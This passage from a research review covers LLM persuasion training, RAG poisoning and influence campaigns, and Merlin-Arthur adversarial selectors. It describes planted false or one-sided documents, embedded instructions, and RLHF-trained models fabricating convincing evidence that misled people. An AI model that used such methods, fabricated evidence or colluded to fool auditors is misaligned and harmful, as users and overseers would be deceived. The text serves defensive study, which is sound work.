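As in ordinary selector training, the receiver is frozen and is given only the message, the prior and its own payoffs, not the sender's rule.

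Cheng and You trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, as the sender, with Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver. The table gives the average change in stance after three rounds for the first of their two training algorithms. It also includes DeepSeek-R1, a much larger sender that had no training on this task.

| Receiver | Small sender, untrained | Small sender, trained | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
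| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

The training also helped with receivers that the sender had not encountered before, so it had learned something that works on more than one model. The gain was large with Mistral and small with Qwen. The choice of receiver mattered more than the training, since even the untrained sender moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. With only one round, the trained sender barely moved Llama (0.03).

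Some of these shifts are larger than any sender could achieve with a rational receiver. If the receiver picks the stance closest to its estimate of where the truth lies on the seven-point scale, its stance is never more than half a point from that estimate. If its prior is also accurate and it knows the sender's rule, its estimates after reading must average to its initial estimate, so its average stance can rise by at most one point. Mistral moved more than one point for every sender in the table. Either it began with inaccurate opinions or it gave one-sided arguments too much weight.

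Evidence, credibility and the impact of a claim were the most common themes in the senders' messages, for both small and large models. Cheng and You also found that trained senders included more information and qualified their statements more. This resembles honest argument, but these categories describe only the form of a message, so an invented statistic would also count as evidence.

### Other ways to train a persuader

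Before each turn, the sender in *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) lists likely objections to its claim and receives a small classifier's estimate of how much the reader agrees with each one. The reward is the change in the reader's agreement, divided by the largest change still possible in that direction. Moving a reader from 80% to 90% therefore earns the same reward as moving one from 0% to 50%, since each closes half of the remaining gap.

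Over three turns, a 3-billion-parameter sender trained this way raised its training reader's agreement by 19.2 points out of 100, compared with 8.4 for the untrained model. A sender trained with the same kind of reward but no information about objections raised it by 14.7. This second sender also became more persuasive to a Llama model it hadn't trained with, but less persuasive to Phi-4, another unfamiliar reader, whose shift fell from 21.5 points to 16.2. Rewarding a sender for moving one reader can therefore make it worse at moving another, though this didn't happen when Han and colleagues started from a different small model.

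The full method made the sender's style more logical. The sender conceded points, answered objections in advance and relied less on emotion and authority. However, the reward depended only on agreement, and a sender can use all of these techniques to argue for a false claim.

Another group used the reader's internal probabilities to guide training. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, had a small sender try to get a simulated person to accept a proposal, for example about healthcare or money. After each turn, they put three yes-or-no questions to the model playing that person, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They took the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" and averaged this over the questions to get a belief score, B. The sender's reward for turn t was

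(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

These rewards added up to half the total change in B over the conversation. The sender also received a larger reward based on the final decision and on a judge model's assessment of its strategy.

The combination led to full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% without the turn-by-turn reward. Much of the difference came from the training signal. When every attempt at a scenario ends with the same decision, a reward for the decision alone can't show which attempt was better, but the belief score often can. This confirms that a sender can learn from changes in a reader's probabilities before those changes affect the reader's answer.

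The belief score was a poor training target by itself. A sender trained only on that score got full acceptance in 19.2% of conversations and conditional acceptance in another 37.5%. It had learned to make the simulated person more receptive without getting a commitment.

The sender trained with the combined reward also worked on readers it hadn't trained with. It got full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of conversations and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, compared with 52% from its training reader. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. The result for GPT-5.6 Luna suggests that developers can't rely on a newer reader to resist. But acceptance rates don't distinguish good advice from bad, and GPT-5.6 Luna may have been right to accept, since a proposal such as seeing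 a doctor can be good advice.

### When people were the judges

In these experiments, the readers during training were all language models. In an earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used people as judges. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common way of training assistants, developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as the reward.

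In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was correct. Training rewarded the model for output that people would approve of, whichever answer it had chosen.

Wen and colleagues tried two such rewards, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points respectively, while the answers became hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. With the first reward, people judged wrongly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

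The untrained model already fabricated evidence, but often so badly that people noticed. After training, its fabrications were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which caused problems even for people who checked them against the passage. Checking quotations therefore gives readers limited protection when they have no time to look for what the sender left out.

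These were small models of 7 billion parameters, and the work is now two years old. More recent models are certainly persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations, and found that the AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. A system can be persuasive whether or not what it says is true.

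Results from model readers may not carry over to people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of arguments with records of which arguments had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A sender trained on a model reader would probably learn to supply what the model overvalues.

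Han and colleagues report much better agreement between models and people, but on a different question. Their human experts read conversations and inferred what the model reader now believed, and their inferences matched its stated opinion 78% of the time. This shows that the model's replies fit its stated opinion, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded the experts.

### How far these results apply to context selection

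Most of these senders were rewarded for moving a reader towards a designated belief or decision, not for getting it to answer correctly. The results therefore apply most directly to a selector whose operator has a preferred answer.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct output. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often than the models trained for approval. This is encouraging, but the reward didn't involve a reader. The models earned it by choosing the right answer, however unconvincing their arguments were. A selector's reward depends on the reader's answer, so it still has some incentive to be convincing.

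The senders also had more freedom than most selectors. Unlike a passage picker that chooses once and can only quote, they could invent text and, in most of the experiments, read the reader's objections and respond to them. The juror's request for a confession shows how useful such feedback can be.

Compressors that write their own summaries, such as CORE-RAG, can invent text, as trained persuaders can, but they are usually rewarded for correct answers. None of the experiments with trained persuaders measured how often a compressor rewarded this way makes up evidence for an answer it has guessed.

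## Poisoned and one-sided documents from outside

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to change the answers of a system that searches the web. Such an outsider is a second sender, whose text reaches the reader only if the retriever finds it and the selector keeps it. On average, a planted document raises the probability of the answer the outsider wants by

P(the document reaches the reader) × (the rise in that answer's probability when it does).

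The first factor depends on the retriever and the selector, and the second on the reader. Security researchers call planting passages "poisoning." An outsider can't delete other people's documents, but when the context holds only five passages, each planted passage that gets in keeps another out.

A planted document can contain false claims, instructions addressed to the model, or true material that supports only one side. Defences against one of these often don't work against the others.

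### False claims

The best-known attack with false claims is PoisonedRAG (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). Its texts had to rank highly for a target question and make the reader give a chosen wrong answer. These two requirements correspond to the two factors above. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded 90% to 97% of the time with five such texts per question in a collection of millions of documents. The size of the collection gave little protection because the planted texts only had to outrank other documents about the same question.

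Newer models resist these attacks better, but not reliably. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five attacks on four cheaper models and four frontier models, and all five worked less well on the frontier models. A version of PoisonedRAG with one planted document succeeded 54.7% of the time on the cheaper models and 42.8% on the frontier ones. For an attack that presents the false answer as an update, the rates were 76.5% and 64.7%.

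This may be because stronger models rely more on their own knowledge when a document contradicts it. An update is harder to dismiss, since the answer the model remembers may once have been right. Developers use retrieval partly to supply facts that are newer than the model, so a model that rejected every update would lose much of the benefit.

Resistance also differs between model families. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which Claude-based systems resisted poisoning much better than others. The *DenialRAG* results for OpenAI's models did not improve steadily from one version to the next.

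Defences help, but their results don't always carry over from one document collection to another. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examined a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages but missed only 6.2% of the passages regenerated from the same template for a medical collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences. Combining defences worked best in that benchmark but still left some risk.

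The usual measure, the attack success rate, can make a defence look better than it is. A refusal to answer counts as a failed attack, so a defence could bring the rate close to zero by refusing most questions. None of the papers reviewed in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reported how often defences led to refusals. Dahal and Xiong (*Prevented is Not Protected*, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. They found defences stopped some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in other cases.

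### Instructions to the model

A planted document can also contain an instruction for the model reading it, such as to recommend a particular product. The instruction provides no evidence about the question, so a model that only weighed evidence would ignore it. The instruction can work because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the retrieved documents together, as text.

Instructions embedded in a document are easier to detect than false claims because ordinary reference text rarely addresses a model. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* describes a checker by Giri and colleagues that reliably blocked such instructions but had trouble with small factual edits, such as one name swapped for another.

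If the selector is a language model, an instruction in a document could influence its choice before the reader sees anything. A selector that quotes word for word would also pass the instruction on, while one that writes a summary might leave it out or follow it.

### True documents from one side

The experiments with true material mostly use controversial questions, on which both sides have real evidence. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, measured the stance of a passage from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning. They take several passages that answer the same question from different sides and find the direction, u, in which their embeddings differ most. Because the topic is the same, this should mainly reflect stance. The polarization score of a passage d with embedding E(d) is its position along that direction:

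PS(d) = u · E(d).

On 350 passages about 50 questions, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposition. Wu and Saxena define bias as the change in score that planted passages cause, so they don't have to decide which answer is neutral.

They then took a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages covering 452 questions and planted one, five or ten machine-written passages that leaned the same way. The reader received the five passages most similar to the question. The share of relevant ordinary passages that the search found fell by 15% to 98%, depending on how many passages they planted. The outsider's added text therefore kept relevant passages from the reader, as a selector can do by leaving them out.

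The answers shifted in the same direction as the planted passages, even though the models were prompted to think critically about what they read. The shifts were similar for Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1. They were smaller for questions with narrower answers, which leave less room for true but one-sided text.

Yang and colleagues found the same effect in newer models. They asked 210 controversial questions on 42 topics, had a separate model classify each answer as for, against or neutral, and calculated a stance score by subtracting the share against from the share for. Two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and judged that all 252 made verifiable claims that their sources supported.

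With Claude Opus 4.8 as the reader, the score was +0.04 before any documents were planted. The table shows how the score changed as planted documents made up more of the documents arguing about each topic.

| Average share planted | Planted in favour | Planted against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The shares are averages within each topic. Even at the highest level, planted documents made up less than 1% of the whole collection. But of the five documents the reader saw, an average of 1.7 were planted when the planted documents were in favour, and 1.4 when they were against.

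Yang and colleagues tested four other models at the 18.9% level, and all four moved towards the planted side. Supporting documents brought their scores to between +0.32 and +0.50. Opposing documents brought three scores to between −0.31 and −0.42, but Gemma 4 31B's only to −0.10.

### Why fact-checking misses it

Fact-checking each claim separately misses this bias, because it comes from which claims appear together. In the aspartame example, IARC's classification and the French study's result would both pass a fact-check, but together they would still mislead a reader that doesn't consider how they were selected.

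Wu and Saxena ran an automated fact-checker on their planted passages and on ordinary ones. Of the sentences it could verify, it marked as true 73% to 79% of those from planted passages, compared with 63% of those from ordinary ones. The checker made mistakes, partly because it checked each sentence out of context, but a filter based on its results would have favoured the planted passages.

Other common checks have the same weakness. One-sided documents tend to agree, so a check for contradictions between them may find none. An accurate summary of one-sided evidence will also pass a check that compares the answer with its context. To detect this kind of bias, a check has to take into account what other evidence was available.

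### Filtering or balancing the evidence

Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, looks for planted passages by comparing stance with similarity to the question. It tries different similarity thresholds, t, and picks the one at which the stance scores below and above it differ most:

t* = argmaxₜ KL(scores below t ‖ scores above t),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then discards everything above the threshold, on the assumption that outsiders write passages to match the question closely. They prove that this separates the two groups perfectly if every planted passage is more similar to the question than every ordinary one. An outsider could try to avoid the filter with milder passages, but those would also move the answer less.

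In the main tests, BiasDef cut the shift in answers to less than a sixth of what it was without the filter. For over 70% of questions, it kept every planted passage out of the reader's context. When no passages were planted, the filter still discarded some, and the share of relevant passages it found fell from 0.64 to 0.56. If the most relevant honest evidence supports one side because the facts do, the filter could remove that evidence.

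Yang and colleagues balance the documents by stance instead of trying to identify planted ones. A small classifier labels each candidate as for, against or neutral, and the selector keeps the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document. It starts with the top 20 results and continues to the 50th if it needs more. In the prompt, they also tell the reader model that its material may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides.

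The table compares this with other ways of choosing five documents when the average planted share is 18.9%. The reader is again Claude Opus 4.8.

| How the five documents were chosen | Planted in favour | Planted against |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ranked | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Highest ranked, with instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Relevant but dissimilar to each other | +0.197 | −0.148 |
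| Balanced by stance | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced by stance, with instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The margins of error are around 0.1, so some differences in the table are not meaningful, but balancing clearly did more than the instruction alone. The rule that favours dissimilar documents let in slightly fewer planted ones than balancing, yet left a larger bias when the planted documents were against. So the number of planted documents matters less than the documents that accompany them. The full defence also worked with the four other models, whose scores ended between −0.03 and +0.06.

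The defence had little downside. When no documents had been planted, a judge model rated the answers about as accurate with the defence as without it, and rated their coverage of arguments higher, at 4.5 out of 5 instead of 4.0. Classifying 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing an answer on a GPU, or 16% on a CPU.

A fixed quota treats both sides as equally well supported. This is reasonable for the questions Yang and colleagues chose, which have no accepted answer. But on a settled question, a system following the same rule would search down to the 50th result for documents on the wrong side. An outsider could then plant two documents and be fairly sure of getting two of the five places. A system that balances evidence would therefore need some way to tell contested questions from settled ones.

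### Cases from 2026

Governments and political groups already publish material for AI systems to find. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes the work of Market Brew, a search-modelling company backed by the firm of Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. Market Brew's team created nine Israel-friendly websites designed to suit how AI platforms choose content. They also built a mock AI platform to see which pages it would pick up, in effect optimising documents against a copy of the selector. They found that text based on solid sources did best.

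In August, a site called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* identified the operator as Piro, an American advertising firm paid by Israel. The reports had no named authors, and the site carried only a small disclaimer, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*.

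It is unclear how well the campaign worked. In *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים*, an article for the news site ynet, Wolman (2026) reported that Israeli officials conceded the results so far were far from impressive. In October, the little-known outlet YAC News reported in *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT had cited material from the Israeli campaigns. A citation shows that a document reached the model, but not that it changed the answer.

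In another case, involving the US congressional elections, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, found that ChatGPT was picking up such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. About half of ChatGPT's answers in NPR's test, 19 in all, cited at least one of the sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

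One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 articles, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in the district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and cited the Beacon for the "most detailed published affordability plan". A site that covers only one candidate will make that candidate's plans look the most detailed, whatever the others have proposed. NPR couldn't find out who ran sites like this one, so the sites may have been meant for voters rather than for AI systems.

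AI search tools have also repeated false content. Planted posts once led DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Southern's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026) describes a deliberate test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but most of the other topics the researchers tried failed. An invented concept probably has an advantage because there is no other writing about it to compete with the planted text.

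### Would a trained selector keep these documents out?

A selector trained on the reader's answers could learn to avoid false documents if it saw them in training, because choosing one would often lead the reader to a wrong answer and the selector would get no reward. It could learn to recognise signs of planted text, or to use its own knowledge to reject false claims. A strong language model might do some of this without special training.

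If the training collection contained no planted documents, the reward would give the selector no reason to learn to avoid them. It might even teach the selector to prefer them, because on honest documents it gets more reward for choosing passages that match the question and state an answer plainly, and planted false documents are written to do both. A successful PoisonedRAG text is similar to the passages s3's searcher selects, except that an outsider has chosen the answer.

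A few planted documents in the training data may not be enough to change this. In an invented example, a selector can't tell planted passages from honest ones and may learn to prefer passages that state an answer plainly. This preference raises accuracy by 3 percentage points on ordinary questions and lowers it by 50 points on questions with a planted false answer. If x is the share of training questions with a planted answer, the preference still raises the average reward when

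0.03(1 − x) > 0.50x,

which holds for any x below about 5.7%. An outsider who targets a few questions after training would face a selector that had learned the preference.

True but one-sided documents are harder to discourage with a correctness reward. Questions like those of Yang and colleagues have no accepted answer, so the reward can't score them, and s3's training data contained no yes-or-no questions. If a developer labelled one side correct, the selector would learn to favour documents supporting it. Even when a question has a correct answer, a selector that guesses better than its reader can earn more reward by choosing a planted document that supports its guess.

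Training on relevance labels might not help either. Huang and colleagues found that such labels can shift retrievers towards machine-written text, and the planted documents in both stance experiments were machine-written.

I therefore expect a selector trained only on correct answers from an honest collection to favour planted documents more often than it filters them out. The two stance experiments can't confirm this, because they compared fixed selection rules rather than selectors trained on a reader's answers. According to *Architecture Matters*, published in May 2026, no earlier work had tested poisoning on agentic systems, which would include searchers like s3.

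## Testing selectors against hostile and rival selectors

A selector and a reader trained only on honest contexts get no practice with misleading ones. Developers can provide that practice by building a second selector to get wrong answers from the same reader. This hostile selector also serves as a test, like the selectors that Perez and colleagues assigned wrong answers.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

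Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, built a training method on this idea and proved a guarantee for it. The reader is a classifier called Arthur, the helpful selector is Merlin and the hostile one is Morgana. For each input, such as an image, training has four steps:

1. Merlin examines the whole input and selects a small part of it, such as a few pixels, to lead Arthur to the correct class.
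2. Morgana selects an equally small part to lead Arthur to the wrong class.
3. Arthur receives each selection without any sign of who made it, and either names a class or answers "don't know".
4. The training procedure adjusts Arthur to name the correct class for Merlin's selections, and to name the correct class or answer "don't know" for Morgana's. If Merlin and Morgana are neural networks, it trains them too.

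Arthur minimises

(1 − γ) L_Merlin + γ L_Morgana,

where the two L terms are its errors on the two kinds of selection and γ sets how much Morgana's count.

Adding Morgana removes Merlin's incentive to use a selection code. Suppose Arthur classifies pictures as boats or islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Without Morgana, Merlin can show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur can learn the code although neither patch is evidence of the class. Morgana can exploit this code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat, so that Arthur answers "island". Since Arthur can't tell which of them sent a patch, its best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then gains nothing from the code and does better by showing part of a boat, which Morgana can't find in a picture of an island.

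Testing with a hostile selector also exposes the problem of one-sided evidence, which can mislead a reader trained on random selections. In the example of the ten test reports, Morgana could find three favourable reports for 62% of bad products, so Arthur would often be wrong if it accepted any product with three favourable reports. If the context had room for six reports, Merlin could show six favourable ones for 85% of good products, while Morgana could do so for only 5% of bad ones. Arthur could then accept products with six favourable reports at little risk.

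### What the error rates guarantee

Completeness is how often Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's selection. Soundness is how often Arthur avoids naming the wrong class when Morgana selects. Their error rates, ε_c and ε_s, are each taken from the class with the higher rate. Developers can measure both on test data.

What they would like to know is the precision of Merlin's selections. For an input y, this is the share of all inputs containing the selected part, M(y), that belong to the same class as y. Averaged over inputs, it is

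Pr(M) = E_y [ P_x( c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y) ) ],

where c(x) is the true class of x. With two equally common classes, a precision of 0.5 means that the selected parts carry no information about the class, and 1 means that they settle it. Precision is hard to measure directly because few inputs share exactly the same part.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower bound on it for two classes:

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

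B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The other two quantities, κ and α, describe the data and Morgana's relative skill. If B, κ and α are all 1 and both error rates are 5%, precision is at least

1 − 0.05 − 0.05/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90.

This guarantees that the selected part carries at least 0.53 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1.

High precision doesn't rule out one-sided evidence. A given set of three favourable test reports has a precision of 0.93, even if a selector picked them from ten reports. Soundness accounts for the selector's freedom to choose, because Morgana, the hostile selector, has the same freedom.

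### A hostile selector has to be good enough

The relative success rate, α, compares Morgana with Merlin on inputs that contain the kinds of evidence Merlin uses. Among these inputs, it is the fraction of the other class on which Morgana fools Arthur, divided by the fraction of Merlin's own class on which Merlin convinces Arthur. Morgana only has to find the kinds of evidence that Merlin uses, but has to find them about as reliably as Merlin does.

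A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sound. If α is 0.1 in the example above, the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.61, which guarantees only 0.03 bits. A tester who wrongly assumed that α was 1 would still report 0.90. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest outside audits for hiring systems, but the auditor's Morgana would have to be as powerful as the company's Merlin, and the company may be able to spend far more on training.

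When selections are small, the tester can remove this doubt by trying every possible one. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, census records have 14 fields, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. A passage picker that keeps three of thirty candidates has 4,060 possible selections, so an exhaustive Morgana would need about that many calls to the reader per question, which is feasible for a test. With a thousand candidates, there would be 166 million selections.

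### Features that mislead only as a group

The other quantity, κ, is the asymmetric feature correlation. It measures how far a set of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread over many inputs of the other. For a feature z from a set F, the calculation compares

P(x contains z | x is in the other class and contains something from F) / P(x contains z | x is in this class and contains something from F).

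For each input in the class that contains at least one feature from F, the calculation takes the highest ratio among those features. It then averages these ratios over the inputs. κ is the largest such average across all classes and all sets F.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. The second has six pictures with one fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so a single fish has a precision of 0.5. Yet Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur will be right on six of the seven pictures in each class. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two pictures with six objects.

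The ratio for each fish is 1 divided by 1/6, so κ is 6. With κ wrongly set to 1, the formula would guarantee a precision of 0.71, although the true precision is 0.5. With the correct κ, the formula guarantees only 0.36. The complement predictor, which looks for evidence among the features left behind, has the same weakness, because it too could exploit the trick on only a few pictures.

Nobody knows how to confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. κ can't exceed the largest number of features in one input, but that number is huge if any subset of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, therefore asked how hard it would be for Merlin and Arthur to deliberately exploit the correlations κ measures. The two would collude to use low-precision selections while keeping completeness and soundness high enough to satisfy an auditor.

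Wäldchen proved that finding the most deceptive selections is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the k points in a network with the most links among them. Each point becomes an input outside the class. Each link becomes two possible selections for inputs inside the class, an honest one that occurs only in inputs inside the class and a deceptive one that also occurs in the two outside inputs at the link's ends. The soundness requirement allows Arthur to fail on at most k outside inputs, so to use as many deceptive selections as possible, Merlin and Arthur must find the k points with the most links among them.

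Approximate solutions are also hard to find if a further conjecture about dense networks holds. In that case, no efficient method could guarantee more than a fraction of roughly 1/m^(1/8) of the maximum deception, where m is the number of possible selections. For a million selections, that fraction is about 18% (ignoring constants), so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient method that always achieves that much. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a particular collection may be easy to exploit. Wäldchen warns that the results don't yet imply that deceptive selection can't happen.

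### Experiments on census records and images

In their first experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to make a biased classifier hide its bias. They trained Merlin and Arthur to accept only men, using census records with 12 fields, and let Merlin show one field per person. They penalized Merlin for showing the field "sex".

With no weight on Morgana, Merlin developed a code, showing the education field for men and the working-hours field for women. With that weight, γ, at 0.67, the code no longer helped. Merlin went back to showing "sex" openly under a moderate penalty and hid it under a high one. When Merlin hid the field, accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

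The researchers had first removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the records because both correlate strongly with sex, and Merlin could have used them to convey it. Morgana can't expose such a substitute, because it does correlate with the class in the data. In a document collection, the tone or source of a passage might similarly correlate with the right answer.

They also checked the bound on handwritten digits, with pairs such as 2 and 4. They could estimate precision by counting, because small selections recur in several images. One feature that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The bound was always below the estimate. It was close for large selections but much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes when it received few pixels.

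The method worked poorly on more complex images until *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2026) replaced pixels with concepts. For photographs, a frozen model scored how well each word in a fixed vocabulary matched the image. Merlin and Morgana each chose 32 concepts to show Arthur. The table compares selecting concepts with selecting pixels, and with an ordinary classifier that sees the whole image.

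| Image set | Pixels: completeness, soundness | Concepts: completeness, soundness | Ordinary classifier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3%, 96.3% | 83.3%, 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 35.1%, 99.7% | 67.0%, 99.9% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6%, 97.7% | 75.4%, 97.9% | 65.8% |

The pixel results show why soundness means little without completeness. On CIFAR-100, Arthur avoided naming a wrong class for 96% of Morgana's selections, but it would have scored 100% by always answering "don't know".

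Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and they didn't calculate the bound. They also measured high soundness only against the Morgana they trained, and a stronger one might lower it.

Another experiment tested whether the method prevents a classifier from relying on shortcuts, using artificial images in which, for example, grey cubes went with one class during training but not in the test. When every training image contained the shortcuts, the method did no better on the three-class version than a similar network without Merlin and Morgana (94.2% against 95.0%). With just 105 images free of shortcuts, it did better (97.1% against 94.8%). This is probably because Morgana can select only what an image contains, so she needs some images in which the shortcut points to the wrong class.

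### What developers have tested on language models

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) applied the method to retrieval-augmented generation. Arthur was a language model with 1 to 4 billion parameters that had to answer a question from a document or reply "Reject". An untrained program played both Merlin and Morgana. It hid one sentence at a time and recorded how Arthur's probabilities changed. As Merlin, it then hid about 60% of the text, starting with the sentences whose removal left the correct answer most probable. As Morgana, it started with the sentences whose removal made a wrong answer most probable.

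The gains were largest on HotpotQA, where every question has an answer, so ordinary training never rewards abstaining. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the soundness of Qwen3 4B from 39% to 24%, while training with Merlin and Morgana raised it to 92%. Accuracy on the full documents was about the same after both kinds of training. On TriviaQA, however, the same model's soundness was lower after training with Merlin and Morgana (85%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (92%). These soundness figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly from the full document.

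The soundness rates are easier to interpret than the guarantee that Deiseroth and colleagues derive from them. To derive it, they assume that κ and α are about 1, without measuring either. The theorem concerns two classes of input, but their two classes, "the correct answer" and "any other answer", describe the model's output. They also report a score for how much of the model's information provably comes from the context, and some of these scores don't match the rates. For an untrained Llama 1B on TriviaQA, with a completeness of 99% and a soundness of 95%, their formula gives 0.68, but the reported score is 0.

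They also used the altered documents to train a retriever, treating successful Merlin versions as good results and some Morgana versions as bad ones. The retriever ranked the right document first more often than with standard training, by 2 to 11 percentage points. But they had weakened it by resetting two of its twelve layers, because the original was already close to perfect on these tests. The gain may be smaller for a retriever that hasn't been weakened.

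*Bounding Hallucinations*, a later article by Parcalabescu, one of the developers, extends the tests to models of up to 32 billion parameters and five sets of questions. It also uses a stricter definition of soundness, which requires a model to abstain when Morgana has hidden the evidence. The earlier definition counted a right answer from memory as sound. Wrong answers from insufficient contexts fell by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with standard training.

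The article also describes a test on 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline, 22 of which the case file doesn't settle. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the method recognised 20 of the 22 as unsettled. The same model without the training recognised 11, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 and Claude Opus 5 recognised 6. The trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15, but Opus 4.8 was more accurate overall, so the trained model must have declined to answer more than ten questions that the file did settle. Each system answered each question only once.

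A weak Morgana lowers the measured error rate, which makes the guarantee too high unless the calculation corrects for α. Parcalabescu writes that a weak Morgana makes the guarantee too pessimistic but not wrong, but this is true of a weak Merlin, which lowers completeness.

These experiments trained readers, and a program that knew the correct answer took Merlin's place, so they don't show how a selector trained on a reader's answers would perform in that role. Morgana could only hide sentences. It couldn't plant documents or search for real evidence that supports a wrong answer, so a reader that resists this Morgana may not resist either tactic. As Parcalabescu notes, a model trained this way will treat misinformation in its context as proof.

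### Rival selectors in front of the same reader

Morgana is present only in training and testing. Developers could also run two selectors with opposite aims and show the reader both selections every time. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional wisdom that such competition brings out all the relevant information, in a setting where the parties can't falsify what they show.

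They found that competition may be unnecessary if the receiver reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. Such a receiver already infers bad news from a single seller's silence. If the receiver lacks that knowledge or skill, competition isn't generally enough. But competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for both when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the receiver is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

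In the example of the ten test reports, this result holds without a length limit but weakens with one. Suppose a second selector wants the product rejected and shows unfavourable reports. If both selectors can show any number of reports, the reader sees all ten, and even a naive reader makes the decision the evidence supports. If each can show only three, the reader sees three of each kind 62% of the time, whether the product is good or bad, and so still puts the chance that it is good at 50%.

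The table gives the average results with the earlier stakes (a gain of 1 for accepting a good product and a loss of 9 for accepting a bad one).

| What the reader sees | Naive reader | Reader that knows the rules |
|---|---|---|
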